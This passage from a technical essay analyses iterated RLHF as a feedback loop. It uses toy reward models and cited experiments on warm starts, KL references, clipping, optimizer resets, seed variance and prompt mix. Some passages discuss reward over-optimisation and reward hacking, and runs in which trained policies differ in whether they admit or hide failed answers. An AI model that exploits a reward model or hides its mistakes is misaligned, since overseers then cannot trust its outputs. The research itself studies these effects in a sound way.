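The ideal loop cycled at a = 1 and τ = 0.5, but training less thoroughly stops the cycle. Near zero, the refitted φ is about −z, so the optimum is at about −2z, a distance of about 3|z| from the policy at z. Covering a fraction k of that distance takes the policy to about (1 − 3k)z, which is closer to zero than z if k is below 2/3. The same bound works from any starting point because |tanh z| never exceeds |z|.

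Resetting the policy each round changes the convergence threshold. If each round starts from the SFT policy at z = 0 and covers a fraction k of the distance to φ/τ, then z′ = kφ/τ, and the loop converges only for k up to ½. At k = 0.6, the warm-started loop settles, while the loop with resets alternates between 83% long and 83% short responses.

The data can also drift while the reward model stays the same. Suppose labellers compare responses, long ones are worth one point more, and φ is correctly 0.5 in every round. At τ = 0.5 and k = ½, 73% of the warm-started policy's responses are long after the first round, 82% after the second, and 85% after the third, approaching 88%. With resets, the share is 73% in every round.

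Practitioners set k indirectly, through settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. In natural policy gradient, an idealised training method, each step moves z by α(φ − τz), where α is the learning rate. After n steps, k is 1 − (1 − ατ)ⁿ. With τ = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the toy loop converges with 200 steps per run (k = 0.63) but cycles with 400 (k = 0.87). Doubling the learning rate has almost the same effect as doubling the steps.

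If ατn is far below 1, the penalty has little effect during the run, and the policy moves to about z + αnφ. This is the last-policy update with 1/(αn) in place of τ. A warm-started policy under a weak penalty therefore accumulates past rewards whichever reference the objective uses. The number of steps and the learning rate then mostly determine how far the policy moves in each run, which the KL coefficient is supposed to control.

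Ordinary gradient ascent on z multiplies each step by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of long responses. This factor is 1 at an even split and about 0.004 when 99.9% of responses are long. A policy that has almost stopped writing short responses learns about 250 times more slowly than a balanced one, even if the reward model scores short responses much higher. The fraction k therefore depends on where the run started.

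Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt in which the base model needs at most six samples, on average, to produce a best response. They prove that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO, first makes the best response exponentially rare and then needs exponentially many steps to bring it back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises. A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get near the optimum, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the best response has become rare. The example is a deliberate worst case, with exact gradients and a fixed reward, but it shows that a rising reward curve doesn't guarantee that the policy is approaching the optimum that defines the ideal D(φ). Moving the KL reference to the latest policy avoids the collapse in their analysis, though their full guarantees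 cover only a simplified class of policies with fixed features.

### Reset against warm start in four rounds of RLHF

Wolf and colleagues compared the starting points in actual RLHF. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for simulated RLHF. In each of four rounds, they sampled two responses to each of 1,000 instructions and had the 7-billion-parameter scoring model choose between them. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model from the same initial checkpoint each time, with a fresh random output layer. They repeated some comparisons with a 160-million-parameter reward model. They trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, evaluating it every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not seen. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one of the reset configurations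 with four.

Each round's policy started in one of three ways. A reset began from the SFT policy, as in Bai and colleagues' iterated training. A warm start began from the previous round's trained policy. Interpolation began from a weighted average of the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy, so that each round kept part of the last one's progress. Interpolation runs used the round's own starting policy as the KL reference. A warm start is interpolation with all the weight on the trained policy, so the comparison changes the KL reference as well as the starting point. The change in reference probably made little difference at a KL coefficient of 0.0001, because such a weak penalty has little effect whichever policy is the reference.

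No other starting point beat the trade-off between true score and drift that reset policies achieved with preference data pooled from all rounds. The warm-started policy over-optimised in the first two rounds and did not recover, and its mean true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Reset policies whose reward models used the same sampling of old and new preference data improved every round.

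Interpolation performed between the other two. Its average true score rose steadily but didn't catch up with that of the reset policies, and seeds that had over-optimised badly didn't recover. It gained a lot from the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match or beat resetting after more rounds. Resetting discards the policy training from each round and has to repeat it in the next.

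Wolf and colleagues attribute the warm start's failure to falling entropy, as the policy concentrated its probability on fewer and fewer responses. The factor of 4p(1 − p) in the toy loop shows how this could stall the policy. Falling entropy could also hurt the reward model, which learns very little from a choice between two nearly identical responses. But Wolf and colleagues did no run that kept the warm start while restoring the entropy, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

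Another of their experiments suggests that the failure came from incomplete training. In some runs with resets, they trained the policy on the mean score of all the reward models so far. With τ this small, the exact optimum would be the response with the highest total score across all rounds. An exactly optimised warm-started policy with a last-policy reference would choose the same response, because its optimum also depends on the sum of past rewards. In practice, policies trained on the mean score did much better in round four than in round one, while the warm-started policy collapsed. The comparison is loose because the two sets of runs may have handled preference data differently. But the gap is large, and the most likely reason is that 6,000 training steps from an already narrow policy leave it far from the optimum.

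Averaging scores across reward models also carries history forward, even if the policy is reset. Wolf and colleagues tried the mean score, the lowest score and an average of the reward models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the mean score brought no significant gain over using only the newest model. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the lowest score came close to the results of pooled data by the fourth round. In all three variants, the next batch of responses depends on several reward models, so it isn't a function of the latest φ alone, even if the developers reset everything else.

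These experiments are small. Four rounds used 4,000 labelled comparisons in total, and one configuration took about 35 hours per seed on a single GPU. Wolf and colleagues justify the small policy by citing earlier work in which policy size didn't affect the shape of the over-optimisation curve. That work studied single rounds, so it doesn't show whether a larger policy would recover from a bad round.

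### Temperature, clipping and the choice of algorithm

Keeping the reward fixed and changing only how training runs is a good way to isolate the effect of the settings. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) did this at NVIDIA in *Scaling Up RL*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

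Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are during training, had a large effect. At a temperature of 0.6, the average reward and the scores on a mathematics competition both fell early in training. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook that of the low-temperature run. Liu and colleagues repeated the test late in training, when the model was already strong, and the higher temperature again gave better results. They caution that the result may not transfer to other models.

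Clipping also affected the results. PPO and GRPO compute the ratio of a response's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, and remove the incentive for further change once the ratio leaves a set interval. Raising the upper limit to 1.4, so that unlikely text could gain probability faster, gave the best validation results and slowed the loss of entropy. A lower limit of 0.8 beat 0.9, even though 0.9 kept entropy higher. Without any countermeasure, entropy dropped sharply at the start and stayed low. A KL coefficient of 0.0001 slowed the decline, although the same value did little to restrain the policy in Wolf and colleagues' runs. The coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards and how the software estimates KL.

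Huang and colleagues recommend tuning the clipping interval together with the KL coefficient τ. In the clipped algorithm they analyse, the policy that samples the responses is also the reference, and rewards lie between −R and R. The narrowest interval guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unclipped runs from e^(−2R/τ) to e^(2R/τ). With R = 1 and τ = 10, that is 0.82 to 1.22, close to the interval of 0.8 to 1.2 that Wolf and colleagues used in PPO. With τ = 1, it widens to 0.14 to 7.4. A developer who lowers τ without changing the clipping interval may therefore be solving a different problem from the stated one, at least within each batch.

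Different algorithms can produce different policies even when each optimises its objective exactly. Some methods replace the KL-penalised objective with a squared loss that fits the policy's log probability ratios to the rewards. Huang and colleagues show that the version behind the Kimi models, which subtracts the average reward for each prompt, contains an extra pull toward the previous policy. Its exact minimum generally differs from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with the same reward, coefficient and reference. A version that compares two responses to the same prompt doesn't have this bias. D must therefore also take the algorithm as an argument.

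*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) directly tests whether the route to an optimum matters in RLHF. If the reward stays the same, i rounds that are each solved exactly, with the previous policy as the reference, have the same optimum as one round with the original reference and a coefficient of τ/i. In the experiment, lowering the coefficient this way clearly beat keeping it constant but did worse than moving the reference. The paper's explanation is that a moving reference keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was reliable in the previous round. In theory, the two schemes have the same target in every round, so at least one of them must have failed to reach it.

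The same work found that the gradient kept shrinking within a round after the reward score had levelled off. Teams often stop training when the reward curve flattens, but the policy can evidently still be changing at that point, so two teams that stop at the same score may have covered different fractions of the distance to convergence.

### Optimizer state

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that bases each step on running averages of past gradients and of their squares. If developers carry these averages into the next round, the first steps still reflect the old reward model. Suppose the old reward model gave higher scores to long responses and the new one gives higher scores to short ones. The average gradient then points toward long responses until the new gradients outweigh the old ones.

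How much inherited optimizer state affects a round depends on the round's length. With the usual decay rate of 0.9 per step, the old average gradient keeps 43% of its weight after eight steps and practically none after a hundred. The average of the squared gradients typically decays at 0.999 per step, so the old average keeps more than 99% of its weight after eight steps. Inherited state would have little direct influence in a 6,000-step round, but it could dominate an eight-step round, and some recent recipes use rounds that short.

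*Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) tested the effect in Rainbow, an agent that learns by trial and error and whose training target changes at regular intervals. Clearing Adam's averages improved performance for every interval length except one step, where Adam has nothing to accumulate. Clearing them when the target changed worked better than clearing them equally often at random moments. The agent wasn't a language model and had no human feedback, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to RLHF, but the mechanism should, because refitting the reward model also changes the target.

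### What developers reset

The question did not arise in the early standard recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure from around the launch of ChatGPT as a single pass through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy training, after which the model was ready to deploy. A fixed reference suits that recipe and remains common. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reference is typically a frozen copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning.

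Longer training has made it more attractive to update the reference policy during a run. Liu and colleagues found that the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss and policy updates shrank. When they simply extended their first run, scores on programming problems fell sharply. Training recovered after what they call a hard reset, which keeps the policy's weights, replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, and resets the optimizer state. Because they always reset the reference and the optimizer together, we can't tell which of the two helped.

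*Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) goes further, with a model that plans the steps of image generation. In each of five rounds, training starts from the previous round's checkpoint and uses it as the reference model. Each round has only eight optimizer steps. Huang and colleagues list the training of Kimi K1.5 and K2 among the methods that update the reference, and say that DeepSeek's procedures periodically reset it. They also name methods that keep it fixed, including online versions of DPO.

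Other pipelines chain different kinds of training. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's eight-stage recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, and RLHF comes last. They found that instruction-following training gained more when it started from the reasoning-trained checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint, which is a warm-start effect in a large model. They also point out that the order of the stages doesn't protect earlier gains, since every later stage updates the same parameters.

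Earlier policies can influence a new one through its training data as well as its weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises DeepSeek-R1's recipe as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the resulting model's best responses, and then more reinforcement learning. Even if developers restarted from the original weights for the second round of fine-tuning, the new policy would still learn from text that the earlier policy wrote and that an earlier reward helped shape.

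These recipes are good evidence that developers carry policies forward and move references, but none is a clean example of the RLHF loop. Liu and colleagues took their rewards from automatic checks, and Chang and colleagues' pipeline goes through RLHF only once, so the recipes can't show how a refitted reward model responds.

### When the settings change between rounds

To describe such a loop, the distribution map needs at least two more arguments:

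$$D(\phi_t,\; s_{t-1},\; \lambda_t)$$

Here s is whatever the round inherits, such as the policy's weights, the reference and the optimizer's averages. The settings λ include the algorithm, the number of steps, the learning rate, the clipping interval, the sampling temperature and the KL coefficient. If developers reset everything in s and keep λ fixed, the data again depend only on φ, apart from randomness in the run, even if training stops far from the optimum. In the toy loop with resets, covering a fraction k of the distance to the optimum gives z′ = kφ/τ, which is still a function of φ. Incomplete training makes the starting point matter, but the same φ leads to different data in different rounds only if state is inherited or the settings change.

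Changing the optimiser settings moves the loop's stable point. In the one-parameter reward model with long responses worth −0.5 and short ones −1.5, a fixed reference and exact optimisation, the stable point is φ = 0.334 when the KL coefficient τ is 2, and φ = 0.253 when τ is 1. If a team lets the loop settle at τ = 2 and then halves τ, its reward model is no longer stable, even though the labellers and prompts haven't changed. The loop will settle again at 0.253 if the team then leaves τ alone, but if the team retunes τ every round, the stable point keeps moving.

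Developers do retune, often in response to what the policy does. Liu and colleagues trained in eight successive runs and tended to intervene when validation scores fell or stopped improving. After the model began to repeat its answers without ending them, they added a penalty for responses that didn't finish properly. Later they doubled the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32, and for the last run they doubled the maximum length and went back to 16. These decisions depended on earlier policies, so the developers' judgement was part of the feedback. A fixed rule, such as replacing the reference whenever a validation score drops by a set amount, could be included in the map as part of s. Case-by-case decisions can't be written as a map in advance, and the only record of the settings is the team's log.

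## Random seeds and reward models that fit equally well

Chance enters the loop even if developers reset the policy every round and never change the settings. A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the initial weights of new layers, the order of the training data and which responses the policy samples during training. Many reward models can match the labellers' judgements about equally well, and the seed determines which one developers get. It also determines which policy they get, out of the many that training on the same reward model could produce.

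### Reward models that comparisons can't separate

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so we can even add a different constant for each prompt without affecting the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + b(x) doesn't change the loss. One reward model might score every answer to a chemistry question around 50 and every limerick around −3, and another might score both around zero, with exactly the same fit.

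Adding a constant b(x) to every score for a prompt doesn't change an exactly optimised policy, because the normaliser Z cancels it. But the constant matters when developers combine reward models by taking the lowest score. If one model scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the lowest score always comes from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the sum toward zero and so determines the constant.

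Other gaps in the data do affect the policy. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that comparison data determine Bradley–Terry scores, up to a constant, only if chains of comparisons connect all the items. In the two-style example, a comparison between two long responses has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, for every value of φ. If the policy writes only long responses, every φ fits equally well and a refit could return any of them. If 98% of its responses are long, only 4% of random pairs include both styles, compared with 50% for an evenly split policy.

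The convergence theorem requires the loss on every data point to have a curvature of at least γ. The loss on a comparison between two long responses has no curvature, so γ is 0 and the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. The earlier toy loop avoided this problem only because the developers fitted φ to numerical scores.

Neural networks add a further problem because many settings of their weights compute the same function. Suppose the toy reward model has two weights that multiply each other, r = uvf, so φ = uv. The settings u = 1, v = 0.5 and u = −1, v = −0.5 both give φ = 0.5. Halfway between them, u and v are both 0, which gives φ = 0. If 0.5 is the best fit, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it isn't convex in the weights. Large networks have many similar symmetries, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged.

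Wolf and colleagues gave each round's reward model a fresh random output layer, so two rounds could produce the same scores from different weights. Under the original definition of stability, such a reward model isn't stable because retraining doesn't return the same parameters, even though the policy responds only to the scores, which haven't changed.

### Stability of scores instead of parameters

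*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) fixes the definition by making the data depend on the model's predictions. The distribution map becomes D(f), where f is the function from inputs to predictions. A model f is stable if no other model in its class has a lower loss on data from D(f). Weight settings that give the same predictions then count as one model. For RLHF, we could also ignore the prompt constants b(x) by treating the difference between two responses' scores as the prediction.

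Their theorem resembles the original one:

$$\|f_t-f_{\mathrm{PS}}\|\;\le\;\left(\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\|f_0-f_{\mathrm{PS}}\|$$

The distance ‖f − f′‖ is the root mean square difference between two models' predictions on the *base distribution*. This is the data before any deployment, which in RLHF would be comparisons of the SFT policy's responses. M is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction, and γ is its smallest curvature. The sensitivity ε now limits the χ² divergence between the distributions that two models cause, which is the average squared relative change in probability. C limits how much larger the mean squared difference between two models can be on the base data than on the data any model causes.

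Measured this way, the Bradley–Terry loss does have curvature, equal to P(1 − P) as a function of the score difference, where P is the predicted preference. If no score difference exceeds five points, the curvature is at least 0.0066. The slope is at most 1, so the theorem applies if √(Cε) is below 0.0066, which is a demanding condition.

C is harder to keep small. At the extremes of the cycle at τ = 0.5, one style makes up 2% of the responses, compared with half under the reference policy. If two reward models can score the styles separately and disagree only about the rare one, their mean squared disagreement is more than 20 times larger on the reference policy's responses than on the new data. With a one-point lead at Wolf and colleagues' τ, that factor would be enormous.

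The theorem also requires the class of models to contain every weighted average of any two members' predictions. A real reward model may not meet this condition, because neural networks of fixed size generally don't. Without this condition, Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the stable point, and only for squared loss. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how well the network can approximate the best predictor.

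The theorem also fails if we replace χ² divergence with the earth mover's distance. In the paper's counterexample, the model is a single slope s, and the best refit in suitable units is 3.75/s. Starting from 1.5, retraining gives 2.5 and then 1.5 again, however small the sensitivity in earth mover's distance. The bound ε = LB/τ for the ideal RLHF loop is therefore not enough to apply the theorem.

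The new definition solves the problem of equivalent weights, and retraining a small neural network in a credit-scoring simulation behaved as the theorem predicts. But refitting constrains a model's predictions only where there are data. Two reward models can score almost every collected response the same way and still give different scores to the responses that the next policy learns to write.

### Equal accuracy, different scores

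Eisenstein and colleagues measured this disagreement. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of just 0.8 points.

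The agreement weakened once the researchers used the reward models to select text. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time. This held at every size, for both summaries and assistant dialogue. The researchers also trained policies by RLHF on the summary task and had pairs of reward models rank fresh responses every 2,000 steps. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty.

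Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more with each other than those that did not. Wolf and colleagues started every round's reward model from the same checkpoint, and other developers are likely to do the same. Pretraining seeds then add no variation between rounds, so the headline disagreement figure overstates how much reward models would disagree in a typical RLHF loop.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) studied a narrower source of variation. They partly trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze everything except its output layer, and continued training with ten output layers in parallel. On each of four benchmark datasets, the ten scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. The margin between the preferred and rejected responses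 also varied, so the reward models differed by more than a constant offset. But with a learning rate of 0.00001 and about 2,000 steps, the new output weights can't have moved far from their random starting values, so some of the disagreement is probably left over from initialisation.

Ordinary language models can also fit equally well while computing different functions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five 300-million-parameter models with different seeds reached nearly the same loss, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Combining such models lowered the loss further, which would not have happened if they were identical. Larger models may vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models converged again faster late in training, while those of smaller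 models never did.

Some errors don't depend on the seed. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% for three of the five assistants. It rose just as much when they averaged all five reward models. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the reward models share, and the error recurs from run to run, so a distribution map could still represent it.

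### One reward, many policies

Even with the reward fixed, training can end at very different policies. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times with the same recipe. The model had to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught it to admit failed attempts. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct. After 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, the 20 policies solved between 34% and 49% of the problems. Their rates of admitting failure ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the solve rate.

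Feng and colleagues then kept the seed fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch into smaller pieces. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Across six ways of dividing the batch, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. When they repeated one of these divisions exactly, all five runs gave identical results.

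Making the seed another argument of the distribution map is therefore a weak remedy. With the seed, software and hardware all fixed, the data are a function of φ. But if rounding errors can move the admission rate from 19% to 85%, a refit that slightly changes every score could probably move it as far, in which case the function would have no useful sensitivity bound.

The runs can also diverge late in training. Feng and colleagues restored a saved state from step 150 and changed only the later sampling. In the most variable of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 percentage points. A plausible reason is that GRPO trains the policy on its own samples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that GRPO depends on differences in reward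 among the responses the current policy has just produced. The responses that happen to appear in an early batch affect the policy, which then generates the later batches.

A behaviour varies more across runs when training specifies it less firmly. Feng and colleagues taught the model the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, and its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. An unrewarded habit is a tie in Xu's sense, because responses with and without it earn the same reward.

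A learned reward model should leave fewer ties than a program that checks arithmetic, since it also scores tone, length and candour. Most RLHF also uses a KL penalty to limit drift from the starting policy. When Feng and colleagues penalised such drift on failed but well-formed answers, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, although slower learning explains part of the drop. Their smaller experiments with some other model families didn't show a large spread.

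Banerjee and colleagues came closer to RLHF by running PPO 80 times on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with the average of their ten reward models as the reward. They scored the resulting policies with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. The policies' average scores had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, and 29% of the policies did no better than the reference policy. Some of this spread is measurement noise, because they sampled only one response per prompt from each policy.

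They reduced the share to 5% by strengthening the KL penalty wherever the ten reward models disagreed, and the mean score did not change significantly. Given the variances they measured, this probably made the whole penalty several times stronger, so simply raising τ might have worked as well.

Performance on the rewarded task usually varies much less. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on programming tasks with three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.7 to 1 percentage point for 7-billion-parameter models and at most about 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter models. In *SD-Search* (2026), five runs of a search-and-answer model averaged 42.8% exact matches, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Properties that are rewarded less directly can vary more. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far a model's decisions depend on its written reasoning,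 and three runs rewarded for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

A steady reward score is therefore weak evidence that an RLHF loop will produce the same data twice. Labellers judge whole responses, including traits that the last reward model did not score. If the responses from one run admit mistakes and those from another hide them, labellers see different text even though both policies received the same reward.

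### Noise in the two-style loop

Near zero, the two-style loop with numerical scores and a fixed reference multiplies φ by −a/τ each round. Now add an independent random error ξ, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

$$\phi_{t+1}=-\frac{a}{\tau}\,\phi_t+\xi_t$$

The error can come from fitting the reward model or from training the policy. If a policy's half-log-odds z misses its target by 0.1, the next fit shifts by about 0.1a.

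Each round multiplies the variance of φ by (a/τ)² and adds 0.01. In the long run these effects balance, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1-(a/\tau)^2}}$$

This spread is about 0.12 when a/τ = 0.5 and 0.32 when a/τ = 0.95. With a = 1, a/τ is also the convergence theorem's ratio εβ/γ, so φ would converge to zero in both loops without noise, but with noise it never settles. In the full loop, the tanh curve flattens, which limits the larger spread to roughly 0.24 but barely changes the smaller one.

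Over four rounds, the loop with a/τ = 0.95 would also be easy to mistake for one that cycles without converging. Successive values of φ have a correlation of −0.95 in the linear version, so φ tends to alternate between positive and negative for many rounds. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample result doesn't help here, because it covers only the error from having too few data points. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reduce the noise from policy training. Averaging four reward models with independent errors would halve the error in the fit, but it wouldn't reduce that noise either.

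With a last-policy reference, the errors can accumulate. In the earlier example where labellers find both styles equally good, one unlucky fit shifted the policy permanently. If every refit misses the correct φ of 0 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, then at τ = 0.5 each round shifts z by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 25 rounds, the standard deviation of z is 1. At z = 1 or z = −1, the policy writes 88% of its responses in one style, even though labellers like both equally and the average fitted φ is 0. Chance can also do lasting damage in a real loop, and some of Wolf and colleagues' seeds never recovered from early over-optimisation.

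### Averaging over seeds

We can get a distribution map back by averaging over seeds. Let ω stand for all the random choices in a round of policy training:

$$\bar D(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,D(\phi,\omega)$$

This map depends on φ alone, so stable and optimal points are well defined again. The average must be over data, not weights. In the model r = uvf, the settings (u, v) = (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) both give r = 0.5f, but averaging them gives a reward model that scores everything 0.

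For the noisy loop above, the stable point of the averaged map is zero, which is a fair description of the loop when a/τ is 0.5 because φ stays close to zero in every run. The stable point can be a very poor description if training has two typical outcomes. Suppose that at φ = 0, where the reward model favours neither style, half the seeds lead to a policy that writes 90% long responses and the other half to one that writes 90% short ones. The averaged data contain equal numbers of long and short responses, so their best fit is φ = 0, and zero is therefore a stable point of the averaged map.

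In an actual round, however, the developers train one policy and collect responses only from it. With a = 1, the refit gives −0.8 if that policy writes mostly long responses and +0.8 if it writes mostly short ones. No single run produces the even split of styles that makes zero stable, so a refit from zero never returns zero.

The runs by Feng and colleagues show how far a single policy can be from the average, though they aren't a full RLHF loop. The policies admitted 63% of their failures on average, but a developer who trained once could have ended up with one that admits 26% or 90%. If developers trained many policies per round and pooled their responses for labelling, the data would come close to the averaged map, at many times the cost. With one policy per round, they can at best expect φ to keep a steady long-run distribution.

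## Prompts and human labels that change between rounds

The policy generates the responses, but people write most of the prompts and judge the results. The prompts and judgments can both change between rounds even if developers train the policy the same way each time. Developers may draw a different random sample of prompts or change the rule for choosing them. People may also react to the deployed model by asking it for different things or judging its answers by a different standard.

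### The share of each kind of prompt

In the two-style example, suppose some prompts ask for an explanation and others for a quick fact. A long answer is worth +1 and a short one −1 for explanations, and the reverse for quick facts. Let w be the share of explanation prompts in the labelled data. The reward model is still r = φf, so its reward doesn't depend on the kind of prompt.

The squared error is (φf − f)² on an explanation prompt and (φf + f)² on a quick-fact prompt. Since f² is always 1, the average loss is

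$$w(\phi-1)^2+(1-w)(\phi+1)^2$$

and it is smallest at φ = 2w − 1. The policy's mix of long and short responses has dropped out. With w fixed, the loop reaches its stable point after one refit, whatever the policy writes.

Changing w flips the policy's style. If w is 0.6, the refit gives φ = 0.2, and with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces long and short responses equally often, 98% of the next policy's responses are long. If the developers then collect data with w = 0.4, φ becomes −0.2 and 98% of responses are short. There is no feedback here, although to an outside observer the change looks like the cycle in the earlier toy loop.

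A random draw can have a similar effect. Suppose the true share is 0.5 and the developers draw 1,000 prompts each round. The sampling error in φ then has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. At τ = 0.5, an error of that size moves the policy from an even split to 53% in one style. At τ = 0.01, it moves the policy to 99.8%, and nearly half of all draws push the policy above 99% in one style or the other. With a million prompts, a typical error would move the policy to just 55% at τ = 0.01.

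Collecting more prompts doesn't correct for a change in the rule for choosing them. A million prompts collected with w = 0.4 only give a more precise estimate of −0.2. Averaging over random draws, as over training seeds, gives a map that depends only on φ. But changing the rule changes the map, and the new map has a different stable point.

Developers can avoid redrawing prompts by using the same full set in every round, as the algorithm that Wolf and colleagues describe does. This removes the variation between rounds, but a set that is unrepresentative by chance then biases every reward model in the same direction, and the loop settles at a point that a different set would not have produced.

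Real reward models can usually distinguish prompts that call for an explanation from prompts that call for a quick fact. If the toy model had a separate parameter for each kind of prompt, it would learn +1 for one and −1 for the other, and w would stop mattering as long as both kinds appeared in the data. An experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is consistent with this. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix between conversations where crowdworkers asked for help with a task and red-teaming conversations, where they tried to provoke harmful answers. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, while larger models were less sensitive to the exact mix.

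The mix also changed a great deal during that project. Helpfulness comparisons made up 51% of the original dataset, 96% of the data on responses that an earlier reward model had selected, and all of the data from the iterated policies. A reward model refitted on the newest data alone would have had no training on harmful requests. Bai and colleagues avoided this by mixing in the older comparisons, so pooling data can protect against a shift in prompts as well as against over-optimisation.

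### Prompts chosen by the policy's results

Some training recipes choose prompts based on how well the current policy handles them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) surveys several of these, all for tasks where a program can check the answer. DAPO, OLMo 3 and Magistral drop a prompt if all the sampled responses get the same reward, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between those responses. AdaRFT gives each prompt a difficulty score from 0 to 100 and trains on the prompts closest to a target difficulty, which rises when the policy's average reward is above a threshold and falls when it is below. In Absolute Zero, the policy writes its own tasks and gets the most reward for those it solves rarely but at least sometimes.

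The equivalent in RLHF would be to send labellers more of the prompts on which the policy does badly. In the toy example, a policy that writes mostly long responses does badly on quick facts, so the developers might set

$$w=\tfrac12-\tfrac{c}{2}\tanh(\phi/\tau)$$

where tanh(φ/τ) is the average of f and c is the strength of the selection. If c is 1 and every response is long, every labelled prompt asks for a quick fact. Putting this w into φ′ = 2w − 1 gives

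$$\phi'=-c\tanh(\phi/\tau)$$

This is the same retraining map as in the earlier toy loop, with c in place of a. The labellers no longer think both styles are equally bad, and the refit doesn't depend directly on the policy's mix of styles, but the policy still affects the refit through the choice of prompts. At c = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, φ ends up alternating between about +0.395 and −0.395. The policy alternates between 83% long and 83% short, and the share of explanation prompts between 30% and 70%.

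The data in this example are still a function of φ, because the selection rule is fixed and φ determines the policy. In AdaRFT, however, the target depends on earlier batches, so two identical policies can receive different prompts. The target is therefore part of the state carried into each round, along with the policy weights and optimiser averages.

Developers who record how they selected prompts can undo the effect by reweighting the labels to match the original mix. In the toy example, reweighting restores φ = 2w − 1 with the original w. Reweighting can't restore prompts that the filter removed entirely.

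Sometimes the selection rule is just a decision by the developers. Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question; for example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training. Policy-training prompts don't necessarily go to labellers, so a team can change the next round's responses this way without changing the mix of prompts that labellers see.

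### Responses that nobody labels

Labellers judge only responses that the policy has sampled, and often only some of those. Banks face a similar problem, known as *selective labels*, because they see repayment outcomes only for the loans they grant. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that selective labels alone can make repeated retraining fail.

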